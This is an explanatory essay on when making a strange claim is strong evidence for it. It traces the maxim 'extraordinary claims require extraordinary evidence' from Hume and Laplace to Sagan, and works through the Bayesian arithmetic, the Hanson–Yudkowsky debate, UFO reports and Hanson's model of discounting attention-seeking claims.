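# Robin Hanson on when an extraordinary claim is itself extraordinary evidence

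## What does "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" mean?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued that a person's making a strange claim is often strong evidence that it is true, since people seldom make such claims without good reason. He also tried to work out when this fails and how much a listener should then discount the claim. His working paper on the subject, *When Do Extraordinary Claims Give Extraordinary Evidence?*, dates from March 2007, according to LessWrong's wiki entry *extraordinary evidence*.

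Hanson accepts, within limits, the maxim "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", as the astronomer Carl Sagan worded it, though his argument seems at first to conflict with it. In *A Model of Extraordinary Claims*, on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that the maxim applies wherever people too easily make claims more extreme than their evidence can justify. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, applied it to any claim with a very low prior probability, meaning one that is improbable before the evidence in question is considered. Much of their disagreement depends on the meaning of "extraordinary", which people have used in different senses when citing the maxim.

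### From Hume to Sagan

The idea is older than any of the famous people credited with it. O'Toole's chronology of the phrase, *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence* (2021), goes back to Benjamin Bayly, who wrote in 1708 that very extraordinary matters "will require a very extraordinary proof". Believers used the idea as freely as sceptics did. Daniel Loxton's history of the slogan, *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (Skepticblog, 2012), includes an 1824 attack on Quaker prophetesses who could work no miracles, and a 1911 book defending spirit photography whose author states the maxim and then tries to satisfy it.

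The classic argument for this maxim comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748). Hume held that people trust witnesses only because experience has shown them that reports usually match the facts. When a witness reports something that seldom or never happens, that experience conflicts with people's experience that such things don't happen. The stronger of the two prevails, but the conflict leaves people less confident in the conclusion.

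Hume distinguished events that are merely unusual from miracles. A healthy man dropping dead is unusual, but people have often seen it happen. Hume thought an Indian prince "reasoned justly" when he refused to believe the first reports of frost. Freezing was extraordinary to someone from a hot country and needed very strong testimony, but it contradicted nothing the prince had seen, because he had never seen water in a Russian winter. A miracle, for Hume, violates the laws of nature, so all experience counts against it. He concluded that no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact".

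Hume did allow that testimony might be enough to establish an extraordinary event. If every author in every language agreed that the whole earth went dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, and travellers everywhere brought back the same tradition, he thought philosophers ought to accept the darkness and look for its cause. But if every historian of England agreed that Queen Elizabeth died, lay buried for a month and then ruled for three more years, he would still assume fraud, because deceit and folly are so common. He treated the cases differently because he could find analogies in nature for the darkness but none for the resurrection.

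The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace defined "extraordinary" in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902). He wrote that we sort possible events into classes and regard as extraordinary "those classes which include a very small number". If an urn holds a million balls, one white and the rest black, drawing the white ball is extraordinary. If the balls are instead numbered from one to a million, drawing number 475,813 is just as improbable, but it seems ordinary because nobody had put that number in a class by itself. So for Laplace, improbability alone does not make an event extraordinary. He added that the more extraordinary an event is, the stronger the proofs it needs.

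Marcello Truzzi, a sociologist and one of the founders of the modern sceptical movement, revived the idea in the 1970s, with "proof" in place of "evidence". In a 1975 letter that Skepticblog reprints, he compared a witness who saw two men shaking hands last Saturday with one who saw two men floating in the air. Three years later, in *On the Extraordinary*, he tried to define the term. Something is extraordinary when it is unexpected, which in science means unexpected under current theory, so extraordinariness comes in degrees and can differ sharply from strangeness. Truzzi thought telepathy was more extraordinary than Bigfoot, though most people find Bigfoot more bizarre, because a new ape would change little in zoology while telepathy would overturn a good deal of psychology. Clairvoyance or precognition would also affect physics.

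The earliest citation Mullins (2015) found for Sagan's version, reported in *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, is from the *Washington Post* of 16 December 1977. Sagan's version became famous through his book *Broca's Brain* (1979) and his television series *Cosmos*. Truzzi, who claimed to have coined the phrase, later complained that Sagan had made it "almost the war cry of some scoffers". Sagan never said what he meant by "extraordinary".

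### The maxim as arithmetic

Many people who use the maxim today, Yudkowsky among them, read it as a consequence of Bayes' rule, the theorem that tells a reasoner how to revise a probability in the light of evidence. The rule is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how probable a reasoner considers a proposition relative to its negation before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the proposition is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the proposition is false. The posterior odds are the odds the reasoner should assign after seeing the evidence.

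An introduction to the subject on LessWrong defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, and extraordinary evidence as evidence with an extreme likelihood ratio in the claim's favour. Suppose the prior odds on a claim are 1 to 1,000,000, and we find evidence that would appear 90% of the time if the claim were true and 0.09% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 1,000, which is strong evidence by everyday standards, but it raises the odds only to 1 to 1,000, so the claim is still almost certainly false. The ratio would have to exceed 1,000,000 to make the claim more likely than not.

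For the ratio to reach a million, the probability of seeing the evidence if the proposition is false has to fall from 0.09% to below 0.00009%. Raising the probability of seeing it if the proposition is true from 90% to 100% only increases the ratio from 1,000 to 1,111. The strength of evidence therefore depends mostly on how rarely it would turn up if the proposition were false. An example on LessWrong involves "Bookcase Aliens", who teleport into houses at night and leave bookcases behind. A new bookcase at a friend's house might have a 50% chance of appearing if the aliens exist and a 1% chance if they don't, which is a ratio of 50. If the aliens were virtually certain to visit that house, the ratio would only double.

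This has two consequences that the slogan tends to obscure. The bookcase is evidence for the aliens, though very weak evidence, and someone who kept finding new bookcases in house after house should gradually begin to suspect aliens. Evidence can also be extraordinary in this sense without being dramatic or expensive. Anyone who reads ten digits off a random number generator rightly comes to believe something that had odds of about ten billion to one against it a moment earlier.

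### The proposition and the assertion

Often a listener's only evidence for a claim is that somebody made it, so it is important to separate two meanings of "claim": what the speaker says (the proposition) and the act of saying it (the assertion). A proposition is not evidence for itself, but an assertion is an event with causes, so it can be evidence like any other event. A commenter on Hanson's original Overcoming Bias post makes the same distinction, adding that the fact that somebody made a statement counts in its favour, though sometimes only a little.

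When the evidence is an assertion, the denominator of the likelihood ratio is the false-claim rate, the chance that someone would assert the proposition if it were false, whether through lying, error or self-deception. When told that a dead man has come back to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the speaker "should either deceive or be deceived" or that the event happened. In modern terms, if the event is very rare and a witness would almost surely report it, the report makes the event more likely than not only when the event's prior probability is higher than the false-claim rate. Hume was comparing the right two quantities, although he had no such formula and spoke of subtracting one body of experience from the other, where Bayes' rule multiplies.

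He also saw that the false-claim rate can be high for reasons unrelated to how odd the event is. His example is marriage gossip. In country towns, he says, two young people of equal rank can't meet twice before the whole neighbourhood says they will marry, because people enjoy telling such news and being the first to tell it. Weddings are ordinary, yet sensible people don't believe these reports without confirmation.

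Laplace put numbers on all this in a later chapter of his essay. He imagined a witness whose statements are true nine times in ten, and an urn of a thousand balls from which somebody has drawn one. In the first case the balls carry numbers and the witness announces number 79. In the second the witness has placed a large stake on 79 and wants people to think it has come up, so that when lying he names it one time in nine. In the third the urn holds 999 black balls and one white, and the witness announces white. The prior odds are 1 to 999 every time. Restated in odds form, his results are these:

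| What the witness announces | False-claim rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number 79, with no stake in it | 1 in 9,990 | 8,991 | 90% |
| Number 79, with a stake in it | 1 in 90 | 81 | 7.5% |
| The white ball | 1 in 10 | 9 | 0.9% |

The witness has the same record of honesty in every case, and the events he reports have the same prior probability, but the listener should believe him only in the first case. The cases differ in how likely he is, when he lies, to tell this particular lie. With no stake in the draw, he has 999 wrong numbers to choose from and will rarely pick 79. A stake gives him a reason to pick it. With the black and white balls, he has only one false thing to say. Laplace grants that the stake in the second case might also make the witness more truthful when 79 does come up, but even perfect honesty there raises the probability only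 to 10/121, about 8%, because it raises only the numerator of the ratio. With a million balls in the black-and-white urn, the chance that the witness is right falls to about 1 in 111,000.

The first row is a serious problem for the view that a low prior is enough to make a claim suspect, and critics of Hume have made the same point with lotteries. It also suggests why Laplace's two urns feel so different, since drawing any particular numbered ball is improbable, but so is any particular false report of one.

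Truzzi disagreed with part of this reasoning. He wanted to judge separately how extraordinary the event is, how credible the witness is, and how plausible the narrative is. He complained that some critics of parapsychology presumed fraud because a result was extraordinary, and so judged the character of the person reporting it by the event. Laplace says that a report is more likely to be false the more extraordinary the event is. The two views are partly compatible, because Laplace keeps the witness's general record fixed at nine in ten and raises only the chance that this one report is false. That is far from a finding of fraud, especially when the witness could be honestly mistaken. But a listener who ignored how extraordinary the event was would believe the report that the white ball was drawn.

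### Deming's objection

The geologist David Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, argues that Sagan's failure to define "extraordinary" has done harm. Sagan was discussing levitation, alien visitors and razor blades that stay sharp inside pyramids, and he thought scientists' opposition to novelty was at least as big a problem as public gullibility. Others then used the maxim against anything outside the mainstream. Deming's main example is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid struck North America about 12,900 years ago and set off a sudden cooling. Its proponents could point to layers of that age with glass and carbon spherules, extra iridium and signs of widespread fire, but two critics still called it an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence.

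His remedy is to call a claim extraordinary only if a massive amount of existing evidence directly contradicts it. He takes this to be Hume's definition and applies it by counting observations. If people have watched lead fall a million times, it takes a million and one observations to establish that lead can hang in the air. The contrary evidence must concern exactly the same thing. Ten million falling stones are not evidence against a flying machine, since stones have no engines or wings. Cold fusion would be extraordinary only if a very large number of identical experiments had already failed. If a new experiment changes even one parameter, the earlier failures don't count against it, and a single success makes the evidence "one-to-zero in favor".

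This is doubtful as history. Hume called frost "extraordinary" to a prince from a hot country, and he asked for strong testimony although nothing in the prince's experience contradicted it. What Deming describes is closer to Hume's miracle. Deming also dismisses Truzzi's definition as a "subjective psychological reaction", but the passage he quotes concerns ordinary surprise, and Truzzi immediately adds that scientists can judge extraordinariness far more reasonably against existing theory.

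A worse problem with the counting rule is that it would lead us to accept perpetual motion machines. Every new design differs from the failed ones in some parameter, so by Deming's standard no evidence stands against it, and its inventor's first favourable report should be enough to establish that it works. Nobody reasons like this, and the Bayesian reading explains why they shouldn't. The failures of similar machines, and the physics that explains those failures, count against the new one even though it isn't identical. The Bayesian reading also supports what was sound in Deming's flying machine example, because background knowledge can raise a prior as well as lower it. LessWrong cites the warming effect of added carbon dioxide, which was an ordinary claim before anyone looked for direct evidence because it is roughly what one would expect from a greenhouse gas.

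Deming's criticism does hold for the prior itself. Bayes' rule determines how strong the evidence must be once the prior odds are known, but it doesn't supply those odds. As Deming says, scientists don't know what is in their urn, whereas Laplace could count the balls in his. Two people who start from odds of 1 to 100 and 1 to 1,000,000 will differ over whether the same evidence is enough. LessWrong itself sets aside what makes a claim extraordinary as "a deep separate topic". So the arithmetic makes the maxim precise but not objective, and a person who calls a claim extraordinary still needs to justify the low prior.

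Deming's rule also would not settle such disputes when the evidence is testimony. He sets a hundred thousand "testaments" of floating lead against a million observations of falling lead, as if every report counted equally, regardless of who made it or why. Hume asked how many witnesses there were, whether they hesitated or insisted too strongly, and what they stood to gain.

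## When is making a claim good evidence that it is true?

Hanson wrote in January 2007 that an "extraordinary claim is usually itself extraordinary evidence," because he would be very unlikely to make such a claim without good reasons to think it true. His examples were unlikely but ordinary facts, such as where somebody happened to be or how a friend's children had died. People believe such reports and are nearly always right to, since hardly anyone invents a story about a friend's dead children. A listener who considered only how rarely such things happen would have to doubt every report of them. Hanson concluded that extra doubt is appropriate when the rate of false claims is unusually high.

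One of Hanson's readers, a physicist, gave a good example. Half an hour before defending his doctorate on 11 September 2001, he opened an email in Czech that described two large aircraft hitting well-known buildings fifty miles away. He believed it at once because the text seemed to come from the Czech Press Agency, which doesn't make jokes of that kind, and the sender had never faked anything so serious. The event was very improbable, but a false report of it from that source was about equally improbable.

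Another reader objected that a speaker's "good reasons" may be good only for the speaker. Someone who claims that aliens abducted him may get attention from it, or feel better about himself, without knowing that this is why he believes it. Hanson could accept this, because the false-claim rate includes false claims of this kind as well as conscious lies. He told Yudkowsky that conscious lying was a smaller problem than people's other tendencies to make dramatic claims on too little evidence.

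### Coins and lotteries

Suppose a man tosses a fair coin 100 times and reports the whole sequence of heads and tails, and suppose he gets it exactly right half the time. The prior probability of any particular sequence is 2^-100, or about 1 in 10^30. It may seem absurd to believe a witness this unreliable about something this improbable. But when he is wrong, he has 2^100 − 1 other sequences to choose from, and if he favours none of them, the chance that he will falsely report this one is only about 2^-101. So the likelihood ratio is

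0.5 / 2^-101 = 2^100

which cancels the prior odds almost exactly. The listener should think it about 50% likely that the sequence is right, which is simply how often the man is right in general.

Now suppose he reports 100 heads. This sequence has the same prior probability as any other, but people who lie or joke about coins are far more likely to choose it. If one person in a thousand would falsely report 100 heads, the likelihood ratio is only 500, and the odds against the report are still more than 10^27 to 1.

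A listener should also consider whether the coin was fair. If one coin in a million has two heads, the odds that the man really saw 100 heads improve to about 1 in 2,000. In practically all the cases where he did, the coin was two-headed, so a witness can accurately report what he saw and still misinterpret it.

Richard Price, the Welsh minister who published Bayes's theorem after Bayes's death, used lotteries to argue against Hume in 1767. People believe a newspaper that prints the winning number, although the odds against that number were enormous and newspapers make mistakes far more often than that. Hume seemed to require testimony to outweigh the improbability of the event, and Price took the example to show that it need not. He was right that the odds against the number shouldn't be compared with the newspaper's general error rate. As with Laplace's numbered balls, they should be compared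 with the much smaller chance that the paper would print this particular number by mistake. But this argument gives little support to reports of miracles. People have told stories of the dead returning in many times and places, often with something to gain, so a false report of a resurrection is more like a false report of 100 heads than like a misprinted lottery number.

A reader's comment on *Strong evidence is common*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the same contrast by separating unlikely claims from "fishy" ones, terms it credits to the philosopher William MacAskill. The evidence for both can look equally good on the surface, but the evidence for a fishy claim would also be quite likely to turn up if some other explanation were true.

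### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Yudkowsky accepted that assertions are evidence, writing, "Extraordinary claims are always extraordinary evidence but sometimes they are not extraordinary enough." He thought Sagan's maxim was meant for claims with an unusually low prior, not for those with an unusually high false-claim rate. He pointed out that when industry pays for studies that find what it wants, people say "He who pays the piper calls the tune." They reserve Sagan's maxim for the paper reporting that human beings can predict a light driven by thermal noise.

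His main example was someone claiming that a cup of coffee violated conservation of angular momentum. He had never heard of anyone lying about that, and thought people were less likely to lie about it than about dead relatives. So the claim would be stronger evidence than most, but he still wouldn't believe it, because as claims become more improbable, the evidence from someone making them strengthens much more slowly.

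Some invented numbers show what he meant. For a rare event that a witness would almost surely report, Hume's comparison amounts to

posterior odds ≈ prior probability / false-claim rate

Suppose a certain kind of tragic death has a prior of one in a million, and one person in ten million would falsely report it. The odds are then 10 to 1 that the report is true. Now suppose the coffee's odd behavior has a prior of 1 in 10^20, and only one person in a billion would falsely report it. This report is a hundred times stronger as evidence, but the odds are still a hundred billion to one against it being true.

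Hanson replied that people invoke the maxim appropriately mainly when the false-claim rate is unusually high. He granted that the two quantities are correlated, but thought that the false-claim rate "drives the problem". He considered it misleading to call some hypotheses too extraordinary, because the more fundamental problem was that some types of people are too gullible about some types of extreme claims.

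Only the ratio of the two numbers matters in the formula, so saying that the prior is too low for the false-claim rate is the same as saying that the false-claim rate is too high for the prior. Yudkowsky made this point himself. If he and Hanson agreed on both numbers for a particular claim, they would have to believe it to the same degree, even if they disagreed about what the proverb was for.

Hanson gives a better argument for his side in his answer to a commenter. If scientists say only "here is some evidence", a listener can combine it with a low prior and there is nothing to be sceptical about. But if they say that a strange effect looks real given all the evidence so far, they have already taken the low prior into account. A listener who discounts the claim again for being improbable is counting the prior twice, unless he thinks that people in that situation tend to claim more than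 their evidence justifies.

If speakers share the listener's prior and assert something only when they have correctly worked out that it is at least 90% likely, then at least 90% of their assertions are true, however strange the subject. They need stronger evidence for stranger claims to meet this standard, so the lower a claim's prior probability, the less often they assert it when it is false. These speakers already follow the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, so the listener can believe what they say without applying it again.

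Real speakers aren't like this, and Yudkowsky's examples suggest one reason. People hallucinate, misread instruments and occasionally go mad, and these errors don't become rarer in proportion to how improbable the reported claim is. If even one report in a billion comes from someone with delusions about physics, no single report can establish a claim with a prior of 1 in 10^20. Yudkowsky therefore seems to be right that the low prior is the main reason to doubt claims that contradict well-tested laws. Two equally careful laboratories might use the same statistical threshold, one to test a painkiller and the other to test whether people can predict thermal noise. Chance alone will give them false positives equally often, so a reader who believes only the painkiller result is relying on the prior. Hanson could still correctly say that the second laboratory announced its result too soon.

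For more ordinary claims, how often people make them falsely is an empirical question. Suppose one kind of claim is a hundred times less probable than another. If people also falsely make it a hundred times less often, its improbability gives a listener no reason to be suspicious. If they falsely make it only ten times less often, it is ten times less credible. If they falsely make it about equally often, it is a hundred times less credible, as with Laplace's white ball. The rate surely varies with the subject, and Hanson wanted to identify the topics on which people too easily believe strange things. A week after the exchange, he said on Overcoming Bias that in practice he expected the desire for attention to distort claims more than imperfect reasoning does, but that he had not shown this.

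### Replication and the number of witnesses

Yudkowsky said he might believe the claim about the coffee if *Physics Today* published the result with at least three replications. He described a replicated scientific report as a special kind of claim, which is stronger evidence because the process behind it filters out false claims. He put far more weight on replication than on peer review. He noted that nobody would have believed in quantum mechanics on the word of a stranger in the street.

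The arithmetic supports him as long as the replications' errors are independent. If each of four experiments has one chance in a thousand of finding an effect that isn't there, all four will do so only once in 10^12 tries. But if there is one chance in ten thousand that all four laboratories share a flaw that always produces the effect, such as a faulty design they copied from each other, the likelihood ratio can't exceed about 10,000, no matter how many more laboratories repeat the experiment in the same way. Yudkowsky himself doubted that replication was always enough, and mentioned journals that claim to publish replicated reports of extrasensory perception. One of his readers added that some fields may only claim to value replication, so it matters how a field conducts and rewards it.

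Hanson's argument also depends on how the listener came to hear the claim. Suppose each person has one chance in a million of falsely claiming, in a given year, to have seen proof of some secret. If the claim comes from a particular friend who would certainly speak up if he had seen such proof, the likelihood ratio is a million, enough to overcome most priors. But in a country of 300 million people, about 300 will make the claim every year even if there is no secret. If there is one, and a single real witness comes forward, there will be about 301. A listener who learns only that somebody has made the claim has learned almost nothing about whether it is true, because he would have heard it in either case.

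The friend's word counts for more than the strangers', even if he is no more honest, because the listener chose him before knowing what he would say but noticed the strangers because of what they said. Acquaintances fall in between. Someone with 200 of them has a one in 5,000 chance of hearing the false claim from at least one of them in a year, so hearing it from one is still fairly strong evidence. Newspapers and the internet draw the most striking stories from the whole population, which removes most of the protection against false claims that Hanson's argument relies on.

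Counting the claims could restore some of their value as evidence. If a listener knew that error alone would produce about 300 claims a year, then 400 would be far too many to explain by chance, which would typically move the total by only about 17. But this requires knowing the rate of false claims to within a few per cent, and for strange claims people seldom know it to within a factor of ten.

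### Hanson on UFO reports

Writing in *Overcoming Bias* in April 2023, Hanson drew what he called an awkward inference from UFO sightings. People around the world had reported more than 100,000 of them since 1940. He judged roughly 5% to be "strong", meaning hard to explain because of many or especially reliable witnesses, physical evidence or other factors. In many of these, the objects also seemed to have abilities far beyond those of any known organisation on Earth. He guessed that at least a thousand cases were both strong and dramatic in this way.

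Hanson considered four explanations: honest error, including hallucination; lies and hoaxes; secret groups on Earth with amazing devices; and secret groups from beyond Earth. He thought error could account for only a modest fraction of the strong dramatic cases, because most of the mistakes would have to be closer to gross incompetence than to a slip. He also thought scattered hoaxers could not explain these cases, so a hoax theory would need a well-funded conspiracy lasting decades. He therefore put "substantial weight" on the two kinds of secret group for at least some cases.

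The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, quotes these passages and objects that Hanson dismisses observer error without argument. Error is the usual explanation for reports of witches, ghosts and Bigfoot, so Thorstad thinks anyone who sets it aside for UFOs should say why. Instead, he found Hanson telling readers who had examined the cases and still disagreed that perhaps they should pay more attention. Thorstad also asks what makes UFO reports better evidence than ghost reports. Hanson's answer was that he had looked at the best evidence for angels, ghosts and fairies and it seemed much worse, which Thorstad calls bare assertion.

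The complaint is fair to the passages Thorstad quotes, but Hanson had given reasons two years earlier. Hanson (2021) wrote in *UFOs Show Govt. Competence As Either Surprisingly High Or Low* that in the hardest cases, many sober-looking people say they saw the same dramatic things under good conditions. They often describe solid objects that move and accelerate in remarkable ways with no visible means of thrust or control. He argued that somewhat misinterpreting what they saw would not lead honest, sane people to make such claims. He accepted that honest mistakes explain most UFO reports, broadly defined. For the hardest cases, he could not decide between aliens and a hoax run by some large organisation, both of which he said he would have found implausible beforehand.

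This is his 2007 argument again, that sober people seldom say such things without good reason. So the main question is how often sober people say such things when nothing extraordinary has happened. In the 1970s the UFO investigator Allan Hendry examined reports from people who had seen known objects, such as advertising aircraft and balloons. He found many so wildly wrong that he warned against taking UFO reports at face value. An object against an empty sky offers few clues to its size or distance, and a witness who misjudges the distance will misjudge the speed too. A reader of Hanson's 2021 post argued that the impossible accelerations instead make an error or a sensor fault more likely, and that a UFO that moved in a physically plausible way would be easier to believe in.

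The errors also need not be common. If a billion people looked at the sky once a month for eighty years, they would take about a trillion looks. A thousand strong dramatic reports would require one spectacular error per billion looks. Hanson may be right that such errors amount to gross incompetence, but it is easy to believe that gross incompetence occurs that rarely, and he was considering the cases that remain after people set aside the ones that are easier to explain.

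His best reply is that the strong cases often have several witnesses. If five people would each make a certain mistake one time in a hundred, and their errors were independent, all five would make it only once in ten billion. But witnesses who stand together see the same light from the same angle, and they usually talk about it before anyone interviews them. They also share cultural ideas of what a UFO looks like, and Thorstad mentions existing cultural narratives as part of the ordinary explanation. When something in the sky would fool almost anyone, a fifth witness adds little to the evidence from the first. Radar and physical traces can add more if they don't depend on the witnesses' interpretation.

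The errors are not independent between cases either. If each of a thousand cases had an independent 1% chance of involving aliens, at least one of them almost certainly would. But the chances all depend on whether there are any aliens here to see. If there are none, all thousand cases have some other explanation. A large number of reports is therefore good evidence only if the reports are more numerous or better than error and deceit would have produced anyway. Comparing them with ghost stories could be a rough test, since those too include sincere reports from several witnesses at once. Neither Hanson's remark that the ghost evidence looks worse nor Thorstad's doubts about it amounts to such a comparison.

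Hanson has also argued that the prior for aliens is higher than most people suppose. In June 2021 he put it at no less than 1 in 10,000 by multiplying four chances of at least 10% each: that life from elsewhere seeded the Sun's stellar nursery, that a sibling star produced an advanced civilisation long ago, that this civilisation held back from expanding but came here, and that it now lets people glimpse it. He compared this with a murder trial, where courts accept testimony even though the prior probability that a given person tried to kill another given person in a given hour is below 1 in 10^12. But a false accusation could name any of a vast number of people and hours, so one naming this person and this hour is also very rare, as with a false report of a particular lottery number. Mistaken UFO witnesses tend to make the same mistake, so their reports are closer to a claim of 100 heads.

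More recently he has turned to evidence that doesn't come from witnesses. In *Pre-Sputnik Earth-Orbit Glints*, Hanson (2025) described brief flashes that a project led by astronomer Beatriz Villarroel found in old records of the sky. He took them for sunlight reflecting off large surfaces in high orbit before humans had put anything there, and called them the strongest evidence so far that some UFOs are aliens. The flashes coincided unusually often with UFO reports and with nuclear tests. The strength of this evidence depends much less on people's honesty and eyesight than on how often flaws in the records, or some natural process, would produce the same flashes on the same dates.

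## How much should a listener discount a claim in Hanson's model?

A week after his exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson posted a mathematical model of their dispute on Overcoming Bias. In it, a man has noisy information about how bad the next disaster will be. He wants attention but also gains from being accurate. He tells a listener how bad he thinks the disaster will be, and the listener must decide what to believe. In a later post, Hanson announced the working paper and extended the model to include people who pass the claim along. His CV lists the paper outside his peer-reviewed and edited work and shows no citations of it as of April 2022.

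### What the claimant will say

Hanson assumes that disasters follow a power law, so that the chance of one with severity greater than x is proportional to x^-v. If v = 1, disasters that kill at least ten million people are a tenth as common as those that kill at least one million. The same holds for ten thousand and one thousand. He measures disasters by their magnitude y, the logarithm of severity, which turns the power law into an exponential prior:

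prior(y) ∝ e^(−v·y)

The claimant receives a signal s, which is normally distributed around the true magnitude with standard deviation d. He shouldn't take it at face value. Small disasters are more common than large ones, so a given signal is more likely to come from a smaller disaster and an upward error than from a larger disaster and a downward one. Multiplying the prior by the bell curve for the signal gives another bell curve of the same width, with its centre moved down to

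z = s − v·d²

This is his honest estimate. (Hanson's post has v·d here, which is right only if d is a variance. The notation here is corrected to d² throughout.)

The attention payoff is a·z', where z' is the magnitude he claims and a is how much he gains from claiming a bigger disaster. For the truth payoff, he has to state a probability for every possible magnitude, and he receives the logarithm of the probability he gave to the one that occurs. A forecaster paid this way does best on average by stating what he really believes. If his beliefs centre on z and he states a curve of the same width centred on z', he expects to lose (z' − z)²/2d². Leaving out constants, his total payoff is

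U = a·z' − (z' − z)²/2d²

The loss from exaggerating depends on the square of the exaggeration, while the gain in attention is proportional to it, so the gain from a very small exaggeration outweighs the loss. Anyone with a positive a therefore does best by exaggerating a little, even if he cares a great deal about the truth. The best claim is z + a·d².

In Hanson's model, the claimant tends to choose better claims but doesn't always find the best one. The chance of each claim is proportional to e^(r·U), where r is the claimant's rationality. If r = 4, a claim whose U is one unit higher than another's is about 55 times as likely. Substituting the formula for U gives a bell curve centred on z + a·d², with variance d²/r. Claims are therefore too high by a·d² on average, with random scatter around that average.

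### What the listener should subtract

The listener knows v, d, a and r, but not the signal. He first subtracts the bias, a·d². This leaves the honest estimate plus a random error with variance d²/r. Because larger disasters are rarer, the error is more likely to have raised the claim than lowered it, so he corrects for it as the claimant corrected his signal, by subtracting v times the variance:

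listener's estimate = z' − a·d² − v·d²/r

The variance of his final beliefs is d²(1 + 1/r), since he inherits the claimant's uncertainty and adds the claimant's noise.

The larger correction, v·d², doesn't appear in this formula because the claimant has already made it. If he wanted no attention and made no mistakes, the listener should believe him, however large the disaster. Subtracting v·d² again would count the prior twice, which is the mistake Hanson described earlier. The listener would have to subtract it himself if the claimant reported the raw signal.

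The attention discount is larger than the prior discount when a·r is greater than v. A more rational claimant makes less noise, so the prior discount shrinks towards zero as r rises, but the attention discount stays the same. Hanson suspected that attention matters more in practice, but he would have needed estimates of a and r for real people to show it.

### An example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that v = 1, a = 0.2 and r = 4, and that the signal is typically wrong by a factor of ten, so d = ln 10 and d² is about 5.3. The claimant receives a signal of 8 billion deaths, roughly everyone alive. His honest estimate is lower by a factor of e^5.3, or about 200, which makes it 40 million. He should give only about a 1% chance to a disaster as large as the signal indicated.

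The claimant's wish for attention multiplies his typical claim by e^1.06, or 2.9, so he will tend to claim about 115 million, with random errors of about a factor of three either way. A listener who hears a claim of 115 million should divide it by 2.9 for attention and by another 3.8 for noise, which leaves 10.6 million. That is well below the claimant's honest estimate, because the listener can't tell whether the claim is typical or has been pushed up by noise. The same elevenfold discount reduces a claim of 40 million to 3.7 million. The discount for noise is larger than the one for attention here because a·r is only 0.8. Hanson's guess about attention would be right only if the claimant's rationality exceeded 5.

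These figures are medians, and the average number of deaths falls less. A listener who hears 40 million should expect about a fifth as many deaths on average as someone whose own honest estimate was 40 million. The listener is more uncertain, which leaves more room for very large disasters, and these contribute most of the average. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention usually cares more about the average.

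The discount also depends on whether the claimant and listener agree about v, which describes how quickly disasters become rarer with size. If the claimant thinks v is 0.5 and the listener thinks it is 1, the listener should subtract a further 0.5·d², which divides the claim by another 14. A claim of 40 million then falls to about 260,000. In this example, the disagreement about v matters more than attention-seeking and carelessness together.

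### Does the discount grow with the claim?

In the example, the listener would divide the claimed number of deaths by eleven whether it was 4,000 or 40 million. Hanson noted that how improbable the claim is beforehand affects neither the correction nor the relative size of its two parts. This seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's reading of the maxim, in which a lower prior calls for more doubt.

The result depends on the exponential prior. A listener's correction for noise depends on how steeply the prior falls near the claim, and an exponential prior falls at the same proportional rate everywhere. If every tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster ten times rarer, a claimed death toll is equally likely to be exaggerated by a given proportion, whatever its size. Improbability still matters in the model, but only through v, so people should discount claims more in subjects where large events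 become rarer faster.

A normal prior gives a different answer. The charity evaluator GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) uses one to argue against trusting rough estimates of how much good a donation would do. Suppose the values of possible actions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates the value of one action at X. If the error in the estimate also has a standard deviation of 1, the listener should believe X/2, so the amount he subtracts grows with the claim, though a larger claim still leaves him with a higher estimate. GiveWell then supposes that the error is as large as the estimate itself. The listener should now believe

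X/(X² + 1)

The listener should expect 0.5 from a claim of 1, about 0.1 from a claim of 10, and about 0.001 from a claim of 1,000. Beyond 1, the more someone claims, the less the listener should expect. GiveWell applies the model to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens to harm an enormous number of people unless he gets a few dollars. Under the model, a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm a hundred.

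*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply, objects that the normal prior gives such values almost no probability to begin with. Its density ten standard deviations from the mean is lower than at the centre by a factor of e^50, or about 10^22. The reply argues that anyone who gets an estimate that far out, with a standard error of only 1, should suspect the prior. GiveWell said its analysis could be extended to skewed quantities by applying it to their logarithms. The reply responds that converting the average logarithm back into ordinary units understates the average value, the same problem as with the medians in Hanson's example.

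Real disasters probably fall somewhere between the two priors. In *Rah Power Laws*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who found that ten of twelve supposed power laws held up only with an added cutoff that makes the largest events much rarer. Hanson accepted that this reduced worst-case fears. Such a cutoff also weakens his result about claims of different sizes. Suppose v = 1 and an exponential cutoff reduces the density to 1/e of its power-law value at a severity of one billion deaths. The prior then falls twice as steeply at one billion as it does for small disasters, and eleven times as steeply at ten billion. The discount would be nearly the same for all claims well below the cutoff, and larger for claims near or above it.

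### Objections to the payoffs

Commenters on Overcoming Bias objected to the attention payoff. Yudkowsky said attention doesn't keep growing with the size of the claim, because people eventually stop believing it. His example was an environmentalist who announces that the greenhouse effect will destroy the galaxy. He thought claims might therefore form two clusters, one near the rational estimate and one near the claim that attracts the most attention.

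Hanson replied that this was only the first model he had tried, and that a quadratic attention payoff could express diminishing returns. It can, and it also changes how listeners should adjust claims. If attention peaks at some magnitude, people whose honest estimates are below the peak will exaggerate, and people whose estimates are above it will understate them to avoid ridicule. To correct for attention, listeners should discount claims less as they approach the peak, and adjust claims beyond it upward. But the sum of two quadratic payoffs is also quadratic and has a single peak, so this change can't produce Yudkowsky's two clusters.

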